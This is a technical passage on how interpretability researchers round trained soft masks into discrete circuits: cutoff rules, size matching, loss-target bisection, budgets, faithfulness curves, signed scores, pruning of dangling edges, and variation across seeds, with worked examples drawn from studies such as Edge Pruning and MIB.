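A cutoff of 0.5 keeps two heads. The scores add up to 3.20, so matching the soft mask's size means keeping three. A budget of four heads sets the number directly, and a target loss of 0.10 requires five. A sweep reports every row of the table.

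### A fixed cutoff

A cutoff of 0.5 needs no extra runs of the model, and it works well when nearly all gates end close to 0 or 1. If no gate lies between 0.1 and 0.9, every cutoff in that range gives the same circuit.

In the six-head example, any cutoff between 0.45 and 0.91 keeps two heads, but 0.4 keeps four and 0.35 keeps five. Removing the three heads just below 0.5 raises the loss from 0.08 to 0.40, so it is sensible to count the gates in the middle of the range before using this rule. The rule also assumes that 0.5 has a clear meaning for the gate, which is doubtful for hard concrete gates, where three reasonable cutoffs can produce three different circuits from the same mask.

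Another way to choose a cutoff is to look for a gap in the scores. *Mask2Cause* (2026), on learning which time series influence others, recommends simple clustering when the scores fall into two well-separated groups. On benchmarks with a known answer, it instead keeps as many links as the true graph has. Circuit researchers can rarely do that, because they know the true circuit's size only for models compiled from known programs.

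Clustering the six heads into two groups keeps the top two, since the widest gap in scores is between 0.91 and 0.45, and this gives the worst circuit in the table. A gap reflects the gates' values at the end of training, and the components below it may still be needed.

### Matching the soft mask's size

The main text of the Edge Pruning paper gives 0.5 as an example cutoff, but Bhaskar and colleagues describe a different rule in their appendix. They average the entries of all the masks to get the share of entries to keep, then use binary search to find the cutoff that rounds that share of entries to 1. These cutoffs were usually between 0.2 and 0.8. A user who wants an exact sparsity can instead search for the cutoff that produces it.

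For the six heads, the average score is $3.20/6=0.533$. The nearest possible share is three heads out of six. A binary search could go as follows:

1. A cutoff of 0.5 keeps two heads, which is too few.
2. A cutoff of 0.25 keeps five, which is too many.
3. A cutoff of 0.375 also keeps five.
4. A cutoff of 0.4375 keeps three, so the search stops.

Size matching assumes that the soft mask has roughly the right total size, even if that size is spread over too many components. In the shared-work example, the mask spreads a total gate value of 0.95 over three identical heads, so size matching keeps one head, which is all the circuit needs. No cutoff can separate three equal scores, so the researcher has to break the tie arbitrarily.

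The assumption fails when training has lowered a useful head's gate. In the volume-control example, the gates were 0.4875 and 0. The best circuit needed both heads, but size matching keeps at most one.

In large masks, many small gates can also add up to a large total. Suppose 300 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges have gates of 0.95 and the rest have gates of about 0.02. The total is about 929, so the rule would keep the 300 clear edges and another 629 whose gates hardly differ from those of the edges it drops. The cutoff would be close to 0.02. A cutoff between 0.2 and 0.8 suggests that no such tail dominated the masks of Bhaskar and colleagues. It doesn't show how many edges a cutoff of 0.5 would have changed, which depends on how many gates lie between 0.5 and the cutoff the search found.

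When gates are random, "size" can also mean either the sum of the noise-free gate values or the expected number of gates that are at least partly open. For 1,000 edges with $\log\alpha=-1$ in the original hard concrete formula, the sum is 223 and the expected number is 645. If the training penalty counted open gates, matching the average gate value gives a much smaller circuit than the one the penalty measured.

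Edge Pruning's second set of gates, on heads and MLPs, can also change the circuit's size. In a hypothetical example, one head has a gate of 0.9 and outgoing edges at 0.8 and 0.6, and another has a gate of 0.3 and outgoing edges at 0.7 and 0.5. The six entries average 0.633, so the rule keeps four: the gate at 0.9 and the edges at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. But the edge at 0.7 starts from the head whose gate was closed, so the final circuit has two edges instead of three. The size to report is the number of edges left after combining the masks.

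Size matching suits a mask whose training controlled its total size and whose scores are somewhat spread out. It needs no computation beyond the search because the model doesn't have to run again, but this also means that a bad result, such as the loss of 0.22 in the six-head example, won't be noticed.

### The smallest set that meets a loss target

A researcher who wants a circuit that reproduces the model to a stated accuracy can fix that accuracy and let it determine the circuit's size. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this for small language models trained with most of their weights at zero. The researchers train a hard mask using a straight-through gradient and a penalty on each open gate. They then search by bisection for the number of components, $k$, that exactly meets the loss target. This sometimes differs substantially from the number that training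 produced.

Bisection tests a size in the middle of the possible range and discards half the remaining range each time. With six heads and a target loss of 0.10, it first tests the top three, whose loss of 0.22 is too high. It then tests the top five, whose loss of 0.08 is low enough, and finally the top four, whose loss of 0.21 is too high, so the answer is five. Finding $k$ this way takes at most eight evaluations for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 15 for its edges.

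A researcher who instead stops when adding heads no longer helps much would stop too early in this example, because the fourth head lowers the loss by only 0.01 but the fifth lowers it by 0.13. The fourth may be useful only together with the fifth, or it may be useless. If it is useless, the other four heads would meet the target without it, but any top-$k$ set that includes the fifth head also includes the fourth. The smallest top-$k$ set that meets the target is therefore not always the smallest set that does.

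Bisection also assumes that the loss never rises as $k$ grows. Suppose the top one to seven components have losses of 0.50, 0.30, 0.09, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05. This can happen if the fourth component interferes with the first three until later components are added. Bisection tests four, then six, and returns seven, although three would have met the target. Testing every size avoids this error and is practical for a few hundred heads.

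If the researcher measures the loss on the training sentences, $k$ may come out too small, because the mask has already adapted to those sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier work evaluated circuits on the same examples used to find them. For their version of the name task with 30 sentence templates, they used 200 examples for training, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing. With such a split, the researcher can choose $k$ on the validation set and report the loss on the test set.

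Circuits chosen by a loss target differ in size across tasks, which makes them harder to compare. For each task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found with at least 85% faithfulness and ran it on the other tasks. The circuit for naming a word's category, as in "diamonds, and other gems", reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on naming the country of a capital city. The capital-city circuit reached only 0.2 on word categories. Hanna and colleagues point out that the category circuit is much larger than the others, which probably helps it on other tasks. Comparing circuits of equal size would have removed that advantage, but the capital-city circuit might then have contained many unnecessary edges.

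### A stated budget

Keeping the top $k$ components is the natural rule when the number of components itself matters. For example, a researcher may only have time to examine 20 heads, or may want to compare two methods using the same number of components. If training used the same $k$, as in the study of introspection by Zou and colleagues, the ranking was at least trained for that cutoff.

Problems arise when the researcher trains for one budget and cuts at another. In a constructed example with a target output of 1, heads A and B work only together, while head C gives a weaker answer on its own.

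| Heads kept | Output |
|---|---|
| A alone or B alone | 0 |
| C alone | 0.6 |
| C with either A or B | 0.6 |
| A and B | 1 |

A mask trained for two heads picks A and B and ranks C third. Keeping only the top head in its ranking leaves A or B, which gives 0, although C alone would give 0.6. A mask trained for one head picks C. Keeping the top two heads in its ranking leaves C and either A or B, which gives 0.6, although A and B together would give 1.

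The best single head is C, but the best pair leaves C out, so no ranking gives the best circuit at both sizes, however well the scores are trained. A score learned at one budget measures how useful a component was alongside the others that were open at that budget.

The remedy is to train a separate mask for each size. Bhaskar and colleagues did this to plot faithfulness against sparsity, using a different target sparsity for each run. A run on GPT-2 small took about 45 minutes on one GPU, so ten sizes would take about 7.5 GPU-hours. A run on CodeLlama-13B took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs, so ten sizes would take about 11,200 GPU-hours.

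Ranking the components once and cutting the ranking at several sizes takes much less compute. Zheng and Shi chose their set of 80 distraction heads this way. They trained with a penalty on the number of removed heads but no fixed budget, then tried sets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 heads on held-out prompts.

The best ranking depended on the cutoff. The table compares three of the rankings. Each score is the share of the lost preference for the right answer that removing the heads restored, where 1 means full recovery.

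| Source of the ranking | Top 20 | Top 40 | Top 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search on a mixture of all relation types | 0.207 | 0.724 | 1.464 |
| Separate search for each relation type | 0.301 | 0.654 | 1.404 |
| How often the separate searches chose each head | 0.364 | 0.639 | 1.350 |

The mixed search did worst at 20 heads and best at 40 and 80. Some of its top heads may have worked mainly in combination with lower-ranked heads, as A does with B, or the order near the top may have been noisy. The measurements don't separate the two explanations.

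They also built a set of 80 heads, the size chosen on held-out data, by taking 40 from the mixed ranking, 20 from a ranking for the related group of relations and 20 from the ranking for the exact relation. This set did better than the top 80 heads of the mixed ranking, which was the best single ranking, scoring 1.550 compared with 1.464.

Choosing $K$ on held-out prompts guards against a bad cutoff, since Zheng and Shi measured the effect of each size directly. But 80 was the largest size they tried, and recovery doubled between 40 and 80, so we can't tell whether a larger set would have been better still. The choice also depends on the goal. Removing 80 heads overshoots full recovery by 46%, while removing 40 falls short by 28%. They wanted to suppress the distraction without harming ordinary answers, and overshooting may be acceptable for that purpose. If the goal were to restore the model's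 original preference as closely as possible, 40 would have been the better of these two sizes.

### A curve instead of a single circuit

A comparison between methods can avoid choosing one size by reporting faithfulness at many sizes. Mueller and colleagues took this approach in *MIB* because they did not want the threshold to affect which method came out ahead. They summarise each curve in two ways:

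$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

Here $k$ is the share of the model's edges in the circuit and $f$ is the normalised faithfulness defined earlier. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, CPR suits finding circuits that do the task well, while CMD suits trying to explain everything the model does on the task, including parts that hurt its performance.

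CMD is still used to compare methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, uses it to compare ways of scoring edges in Llama 3.1. But a single area doesn't show where on the curve a method does well. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) lists the ten sizes used to approximate the integrals: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of edges. Six of the ten are at or below 5%, but each interval between sizes is weighted by its width, so the interval from 50% to 100% gets half the weight and sizes below 1% get only about 1% of it.

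Two hypothetical curves show how much this matters. Suppose one method recovers nothing with up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% onwards. With straight lines between the points, its CMD is 0.014. A second method is perfect at every size up to 10%, drops to 0.9 at 20% and 50%, and returns to 1 with the full model. Its CMD is 0.060, more than four times as high. The second method is far better for someone who wants a circuit small enough to study, despite its worse CMD. Publishing the curve, or the values at a few small sizes, avoids this problem.

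The spacing between the tested circuit sizes also matters. *IBCircuit* (2026) compares how well methods recover hand-traced circuits in GPT-2 small when they keep 10% to 100% of the nodes, in steps of 10%. Its own method did better than the others on the name task, but worse than ACDC on a task about completing a range of years. The hand-traced circuit for the name task has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, so only the 10% and 20% settings are close to its size.

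The budget problem also affects a curve made by cutting one trained mask at many sizes. In the example with heads A, B and C, a mask trained for two heads is perfect at that size but useless when cut to one, so its curve looks poor at small sizes. The same method would find C if retrained for one head.

### How much neighbouring cutoffs change

A study that needs one circuit can still use a sweep to choose it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) plots the share of edges kept against the divergence from the full model. It considers only cutoffs on the Pareto frontier, where no other cutoff gives both a smaller circuit and a lower divergence. It then chooses one cutoff per model using validation data from a control group of inputs, so that the choice does not favour any of the groups it compares.

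The frontier narrows the choice only when some cutoffs are clearly bad. In the six-head example, the loss falls with every added head, so every size is on the frontier and the researcher needs another reason to prefer one.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also gives results for the next cutoff on either side of the chosen one. Circuit size changed by a factor of about two to three, but the measure of how well circuits transfer between groups of inputs changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. The study's conclusions about transfer therefore don't depend much on the cutoff, though a claim about how many edges the behaviour needs would depend on it heavily.

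Applying several cutoffs to a single list of scores and keeping the components that pass them all doesn't help identify the reliable ones, because the result is the same as applying the strictest cutoff alone. In the six-head example, the heads that appear in the top two, top three, top four and top five are the top two.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) describes this problem and a way around it for attribution graphs, which link learned features by their direct effects on one another for a single prompt. Pruning such a graph requires a node threshold and an edge threshold. Parekh prunes the graph under several settings, some with a strict node threshold and a loose edge threshold and others with the reverse, so that no setting's result contains all the others. The method then keeps only the edges that survive every setting.

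On Gemma-2-2B, the surviving edges matched a single setting's result on all 50 prompts with three nested settings, but on only eight with nine crossed settings. On 47 of the 50 prompts, the surviving edges retained more of the graph's total influence than the same number of edges chosen by influence ranking. However, the best single setting for each prompt, chosen in hindsight, beat the surviving edges on 44 prompts.

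These graphs are not trained masks, and retained influence is a sum of edge weights, which is weaker evidence than an ablation. Still, masks with separate gates for nodes and edges, such as those from Edge Pruning, also have two thresholds, and a researcher could test combinations of them in the same way.

### Scores with a sign

Gradient-based scoring methods give some edges negative scores, which mean that those edges lower performance on the task. The researcher must then decide whether to rank edges by the score or by its absolute value.

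Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute score. Ranking by signed score would give circuits that perform better, but it would leave out the negative name mover heads and others like them. *MIB* ranks by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

Absolute values can go wrong in the other direction by selecting too many negative edges. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, address this by reserving a share of the budget for the edges with the highest positive scores and filling the rest by absolute value. In a constructed example, five edges have purely additive effects of 5, −4, −3.5, 3 and 2.5, so the full model's output is 3. With a budget of three edges, the rules give:

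| Rule | Edges kept | Output | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest signed scores | 5, 3, 2.5 | 10.5 | 3.50 |
| Highest absolute scores | 5, −4, −3.5 | −2.5 | −0.83 |
| Two highest positive, then absolute | 5, 3, −4 | 4 | 1.33 |

The signed ranking performs best by far, and the mixed rule comes closest to the model. The best share of positive edges varied between models and tasks, so Nikankin and colleagues had to tune it on validation data each time.

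The sign of an edge's score can be unreliable. When the scores were recomputed on ten random resamples of the training data, 9.1% of GPT-2's edges on the name task had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. Dropping edges whose scores did not consistently have the same sign improved CPR on most tasks, but on the name task in GPT-2 it more than doubled the validation CMD, from 0.041 to 0.097.

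A gate between 0 and 1 has no sign, so the training loss determines whether a learned mask keeps a negative head. If the loss rewards a close match to the full model, a negative head can get a high gate value. If it rewards only a larger logit difference, the head's gate closes. The gate parameter $w$ has a sign, but a negative value means that training closed the gate. Ranking heads by the absolute value of $w$ would therefore be a mistake, since a head at −5 would rank above one at 3.

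### Edges that lead nowhere

A set of edges may include some that can't affect the result. If a head has incoming edges in the circuit but no outgoing ones, its output never reaches the next-word prediction. If it has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, all its inputs are corrupted, so it passes on the same value as it would if it were ablated. Hanna and colleagues remove both kinds of head along with their edges, and repeat this until no such heads are left.

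The removal can greatly change the circuit's size. In a test of subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, edges were chosen with edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient-based method. At nominal sizes of 100 and 200 edges, none remained after the removal. At 1,000 edges, 807 remained, compared with 916 and 970 for two improved versions of EAP, so circuits with the same nominal size differed by up to 20% in actual size.

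Under corrupted-input ablation, removing these edges leaves the circuit's output unchanged, so the smaller number is the right one to report. Under mean ablation, a head that receives only average inputs doesn't necessarily produce its average output. Removing it can therefore change the loss, so the researcher should measure the loss again afterwards.

Masks over whole heads don't have this problem, because each head keeps all its connections. Edge selection can take connections into account from the start. Hanna and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that begins at the model's output. At each step it considers only edges that lead into the circuit chosen so far, and adds the one with the highest absolute score. Every chosen edge therefore has a path to the output, though not necessarily one from the input. They found that greedy selection gave more faithful circuits than taking the top $n$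 edges.

In a constructed example, one route runs from the input through A and B to the output, with edge scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. Another runs through C, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. The budget is three edges.

- Taking the top three edges keeps input to A, A to B, and input to C. None of them reaches the output, so the removal leaves no edges.
- The greedy algorithm adds C to output, then input to C, then B to output. B has no input, so the removal leaves the two edges through C.
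- A search over all connected sets within the budget finds the three edges through A and B, which have the highest total score, 1.7.

Nikankin and colleagues do that last kind of search with integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best yes-or-no choices under constraints. Their constraints limit the number of edges and require every head or MLP in the circuit to have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge.

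They report that this search achieved clearly higher total scores than the greedy algorithm, but not significantly higher faithfulness. Combined with the reserved share of positive edges, it slightly improved test CMD on four of six model-task pairs, for example from 0.0308 to 0.0294 on the name task in GPT-2. On the same task in Gemma-2 2B, CMD worsened from 0.0658 to 0.0760. The search also became too computationally demanding for larger models.

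Nikankin and colleagues attribute the small gains to inaccurate scores. But even if the score for each edge were accurate, adding them up would miss cases where edges A and B are useful only together. Adding up learned gates has the same limitation. A more exact search over the gates can therefore meet the budget and keep the circuit connected, but the researcher still has to run that circuit to learn how well it matches the model.

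## Cases where rounding changed the result

Turning a trained mask into a circuit can change the score, the size or which heads or neurons are included, and any one of these can change without the others. For example, if two heads do the same job and the mask keeps one of them, swapping it for the other changes which heads are included but not the size or the score.

Changes in score, size and membership each need a separate comparison. To measure the change in score, called the discretisation gap, the researcher compares the soft and hard masks on the same test sentences. For size, the researcher compares the number of components that training converged to with the number reported, and for membership, the sets themselves, preferably at equal size.

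### A circuit that changed size after training

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* provides the clearest case of a change in circuit size. Researchers at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The components are much smaller than heads and include single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single numbers that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. The researchers use mean ablation, with averages taken over the training text.

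The mask training has four parts:

1. Every component has a gate parameter that starts close to 0.1, so nearly all gates begin open.
2. The model runs with hard gates, which are open when the parameter is above 0, and a straight-through estimator takes the gradient from a sigmoid.
3. The loss is the task's cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the right token a high probability, plus a charge for each open gate.
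4. After every step, the procedure clamps each parameter to the range from −1 to 1.

The clamp keeps scores between −1 and 1, so training can still reopen closed gates. With a sigmoid at temperature 1, the slope is 0.25 at the cutoff and 0.197 at either limit, which is 79% of the maximum. At −5 the slope would be 0.007, and plain gradient descent could hardly reopen the gate.

The size penalty started at 0.0001 per component before tuning. At that value, closing a gate lowers the total loss only if it raises the task loss by less than 0.0001. This doesn't determine the final task loss, so one run might end at 0.08 and another at 0.25. The researchers wanted every circuit to have a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of 86% on the right token if every prompt is equally hard, so they reset the number of components, $k$, by bisection after training. They report that this sometimes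 changed $k$ substantially, but they don't say by how much.

The shift in size arises because training applies a penalty per component, while the final selection uses a target loss. It isn't a discretisation gap, since no gate is ever fractional in this procedure. Suppose a run ends with 400 open gates and a loss of 0.11, and dropping 150 components raises the loss to the target of 0.15. The reported circuit then has 250 components, and the trained mask is 60% larger.

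Changing $k$ also requires ranking the components. If they are ranked by their gate parameters, the clamp can create ties, because it holds a parameter at 1 even if training keeps pushing it upwards. Components of very different importance could all finish at 1. If 300 did, and only 200 were needed to reach the target loss, the ranking would not determine which 200 to keep.

The researchers also found that the selected sets often include components with a negligible effect on the loss, even after pruning. They removed these by hand from the three circuits they studied closely, spending about a day on each. The automatically selected $k$ is therefore an upper limit on the size needed. This affects their main comparison less, because they pruned the weight-sparse and ordinary models with the same procedure and target. Circuits were about 16 times smaller in a weight-sparse model than in an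 ordinary one with the same loss on general text.

### Correcting the confidence of the rounded model

The researchers also found that their discretised models were often badly calibrated, meaning the predicted probabilities did not match how often the answers were right. They corrected this by fitting a scale and a shift to the model's output logits, using 16 steps of LBFGS, a standard optimiser that suits problems with few parameters. They say it is unclear whether this correction is principled in general.

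Scaling a circuit's logits can change whether it meets the loss target. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a logit 1 higher than the wrong one on every prompt. The right answer then has a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31, well above the target. Multiplying the logits by 2 raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the circuit now passes, although its components and its ranking of the answers haven't changed.

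Adding a different constant to each answer's logit can even change which answer the circuit chooses. Suppose the logit for a double quotation mark exceeds the logit for a single one by 2.5 when double is right and by 0.5 when single is right. The circuit always chooses double, so it is right half the time and has a loss of 0.53. Subtracting 1.5 from the difference makes every answer right, and doubling the result lowers the loss to 0.13. The circuit contained the information needed for the task, but it needed the fitted shift to answer correctly every time and the fitted scale to reach a loss of 0.13.

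Such a correction is reasonable if the claim is that these components distinguish the two cases, but it hides an error if the claim is that they reproduce the model's output. Reporting the loss before and after the fit would let readers judge both claims.

The correction can also affect which components a circuit needs. In the circuit that decides whether to close one list bracket or two, ablating the last MLP raised the loss. The researchers could remove this MLP if they rescaled one channel written by an earlier attention layer, which they describe as equivalent to the scale and shift of the logits. The MLP was therefore mostly adjusting the strength of an existing signal.

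On general text, zeroing the MLP's contribution raised loss by 0.000269 per token, while replacing it with a linear function raised loss by 0.000058, about a fifth as much. This supports treating the MLP as redundant for this purpose. The researchers still advise caution, because rescaling applied freely can hide cases where one component carries several signals at once.

### The effect of tuning on circuit size

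To find each circuit in the weight-sparse study, the researchers searched over eight settings, including the penalty per component, the learning rate and the temperature of the sigmoid in the backward pass. They ran 32 rounds of eight pruning runs for every combination of model and task, or 256 runs per circuit and 5,120 for the 20 tasks on one model. Results were generally poor in the first rounds and much better towards the end.

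A difference in results between two rounding methods means little unless both were tuned with similar care, because a poorly chosen sparsity penalty or learning rate can by itself make a circuit much larger.

This limits what readers can conclude from the researchers' attempt to prune with hard concrete gates, which they say could not beat their own method. They give no scores for that attempt, so readers can't tell whether the soft masks were already worse or whether rounding made them worse. The same appendix compares measured losses for a different task, training the weight-sparse models themselves. Hard concrete gates gave a slightly higher loss at every sparsity than keeping the largest weights, even after the researchers changed how the gates were initialized and set a minimum for the size penalty.

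### An upper limit on the loss in score

The weight-sparse study and DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, both train with hard gates, so neither has a soft score to compare with the hard one. In DiscoGP, the only remaining difference is between the random masks used in training and the single mask chosen at the end.

Edge Pruning trains with fractional gates, and Bhaskar and colleagues score the rounded circuits. Those scores still put an upper bound on the damage from rounding, because a divergence can't be below 0 and so the discretisation gap can't exceed the hard mask's divergence.

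On the name task with 30 templates, they compared methods at a sparsity of 96.6%, where about 1,100 edges remain:

| Training examples | Divergence of the Edge Pruning circuit | Divergence of the ACDC circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | not run |

Rounding therefore added at most 0.25 to the divergence in these runs, and possibly much less. For example, if the soft mask trained on 200 examples had a divergence of 0.15, rounding would have added 0.10. Edge Pruning kept its lead over ACDC after rounding.

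The limit is much less useful for very small circuits. One task asks for the pronoun that completes sentences such as "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't". At a sparsity of 99.79%, the circuit's divergence was 0.49 and it chose the right pronoun 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Any circuit this small might fail, or the soft mask might have worked well and lost its accuracy in rounding. Scoring the soft mask on the same test sentences would show which explanation is right, and would take only one more pass through the test set.

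### Twelve runs with equal scores and different edges

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested how much the members of a circuit vary with the random seed. They trained 12 masks on GPT-2 small for each of three tasks, changing only the seed. The target sparsities were 97.5% for the name task, 97.0% for the pronoun task and 99.0% for a task about completing a range of years. Within each task, the final sparsities and divergences were nearly the same in all 12 runs.

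The edges were less consistent. For every pair of runs on a task, Bhaskar and colleagues computed the intersection over union,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. Across the 66 pairs, the values were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7.

Jaccard overlap, $J$, can make circuits seem more different than they are. Two circuits of equal size share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their edges, which is 67% at $J = 0.5$ and 82% at $J = 0.7$. A name-task circuit at 97.5% sparsity has about 810 edges, so at these overlaps two runs would share roughly 540 to 670 edges, and each would have 140 to 270 that the other lacks. Two random sets of that size would share only about 20.

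Most of the edges found in one run would appear again in a second run, but between a fifth and a third would not, even though the new circuit would be the same size and match the model equally well. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components may be vital while others are redundant.

### Circuits trained to avoid one another

Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits on purpose. Their two name-task circuits with only 96 edges in common came from adding a penalty to DiscoGP's training loss. If $R$ is the set of edges in an earlier circuit, $E$ is the set of all edges and $l_e$ is the gate parameter of edge $e$, the penalty is

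$$\mathcal L_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

Each term is the probability that an edge from the earlier circuit is open again. The rest of the loss is lower when the circuit does the task, when the model without the circuit fails at it, and when the circuit is smaller.

The two circuits overlap by 4.1%, which the paper describes as close to chance. Random sets of the same two sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%, so the real overlap, though still very small, is about twice the chance level. On eight other tasks, mostly about grammatical agreement, the paired circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0% and had accuracies between 91% and 100%.

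The penalty is not the main source of variety. Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times on the name task with the penalty and 20 times with only different random starting values:

| Training | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least one | Average size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting values only | 20 | 6,560 | 987 | 99.95% |
| With the overlap penalty | 11 | 7,382 | 929 | 99.59% |

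Even without the penalty, the runs together used about a fifth of the model's edges. The small number of edges common to all 20 circuits is weaker evidence of disagreement, because an edge drops out of that count if a single run misses it. An edge that each run selects with 90% probability would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time.

A small core of edges was fairly stable across runs while hundreds of others changed, and this core also matters for accuracy. Chen and colleagues intersected their circuits down to 11 edges, and a circuit with only those edges still had an accuracy above 90% on the name task. With only the three edges mentioned earlier, accuracy is 86.7%. When the researchers banned all three at once, instead of one at a time, the search found no circuit for the full name task with an accuracy above 80%. It succeeded only after they split the task by the order in which the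 two names appear.

### How the training loss affects the choice of members

Those circuits are equally accurate, but accuracy is a lenient test. It only measures whether the right name scores higher than the wrong one, so two circuits can both reach 100% with very different probabilities. Chen and colleagues checked how much this matters by running Edge Pruning with two losses on the name task and on a task of completing a Python function's documentation. One loss matches the full model's entire distribution over next words, as in the original method, and the other rewards only the right answer.

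| Task | Training loss | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | match the distribution | 0.340 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Names | right answer only | 0.064 | 320 | 98.65% |
| Documentation | match the distribution | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.25% |
| Documentation | right answer only | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.75% |

The stricter loss, which requires matching the whole distribution, made the circuits larger and much more alike. Chen and colleagues conclude that this loss makes the method look more stable than it is. Another explanation is that fewer sets of edges may be able to reproduce every probability than to pick the right name, which would leave fewer equally good circuits to choose from. Either way, overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the training loss.

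The figure of 0.340 is below the 0.5 to 0.7 from Bhaskar and colleagues, but it is the lowest of the runs, and the circuits were also smaller.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits with nearly equal effects. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the model's output, so a circuit's effect is the sum over its edges. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. If the right answer also scores far enough above the alternatives, the small difference between those circuits doesn't change the prediction.

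The counting step guarantees that two circuits match only when there are more circuits than possible outcomes. The proof treats GPT-2 small as having 156 removable parts, which allow at most about $6\times10^{45}$ circuits of any one size. If each prompt's score can take ten distinguishable values, 46 prompts allow $10^{46}$ outcomes, which is too many for the guarantee to hold. The step also shows only that the two circuits agree with each other, and the proof separately assumes that both stay close to the full model. The trained circuits are therefore better evidence than the theorem that near-equal alternatives exist.

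### What a near-tie does at the cutoff

Rounding most affects which heads or neurons are selected when alternatives end up with similar scores. In the shared-work example, identical heads can divide the work in any proportion as long as their gates add up to 0.95. With two such heads, A could have a gate of 0.51 and B a gate of 0.44.

| Cutoff | Heads kept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | none | 1 |
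| 0.50 | A | 0 |
| 0.43 | A and B | 0 |

Raising the cutoff by 0.02 destroys the circuit, and lowering it by 0.07 doubles its size. But as long as the ranking of the heads stays the same, moving the cutoff only adds or removes heads and never swaps one head for another.

A swap happens when the order of the scores also changes, which is easy when they are nearly tied. If training had stopped a few steps later with A at 0.47 and B at 0.48, the soft loss would be the same, but B would be selected under a budget of one head.

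Edge Pruning has one set of gates for edges and another for the heads they come from, so the rounding rule can change the order of the edges without any training. Suppose one edge has a gate of 0.95 and comes from a head with a gate of 0.60, while a second edge has a gate of 0.75 and comes from a head with a gate of 0.80. Ranking by the edge gate alone puts the first edge on top. Ranking by the product of the two gates puts the second edge on top, with 0.60 against 0.57 for the first.

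Bhaskar and colleagues found some evidence that real circuits drop substitutes in this way. They removed each edge in a circuit, first from the full model and then from the circuit, and measured the divergence each time. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Removing some other edges made no difference to the model but a small difference to the circuit, which they attribute to backup components that can compensate in the model but that the circuit lacks.

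### Separating rounding from the random seed

Chen and colleagues explain that in Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, the seed determines both the starting gate parameters and the random noise at every training step. Two runs can therefore choose different edges long before the cutoff, so none of the overlaps between runs measures the effect of rounding alone.

Two constructed pairs of runs show the difference. Heads A and B again do the same job, and the cutoff is 0.5.

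| | Run 1 (A, B) | Run 2 (A, B) | Overlap before rounding | Overlap after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training chose different heads | 0.94, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.94 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Rounding separated similar masks | 0.51, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.51 | 0.86 | 0 |

The overlap before rounding is the sum of the smaller gate value for each head or neuron, divided by the sum of the larger ones. This equals the intersection over union when all gates are 0 or 1. The final circuits are completely different in both pairs. In the first pair, the soft masks already disagreed and rounding barely changed them. In the second, the soft masks differed only slightly, and the cutoff made the difference complete. Readers can't distinguish the two cases if a study publishes only the final circuits.

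A separate check is to round the same trained mask by several reasonable rules, so that any change in the selected heads or neurons comes from the rule. Retraining with different seeds and one fixed rule shows how much the selection varies with the seed, although this variation still includes differences that rounding enlarged.

Circuits can also vary when there is no soft mask to round, as ACDC's do. Chen and colleagues kept ACDC's threshold at 0.00398 and changed only the arbitrary order in which it visited heads within the same layer. On the name task with corrupted-input ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, and 608 appeared in at least one.

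The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues found two circuits in CodeLlama-13B for evaluating logical expressions, one when the prompt gave an instruction and one when it gave worked examples. The circuits have 1,041 and 1,464 edges and share 653, an overlap of 0.35. That is far more than chance, which supports their conclusion that the two settings share mechanisms. The unshared edges are harder to interpret. On GPT-2 small, two runs on the same task already differed in a fifth to a third of their edges, so some of the unshared edges may reflect the seed rather than the kind of prompt. Repeated runs with the same prompts and different seeds would show how many.

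### Masks that stayed nested in Gemma 9B

A circuit's members don't always change when its size does. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, trained masks over features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. The researchers placed four autoencoders in the residual stream, about ten layers apart. They used the annealed gates of Savarese and colleagues and trained each circuit to match the full model's logit difference.

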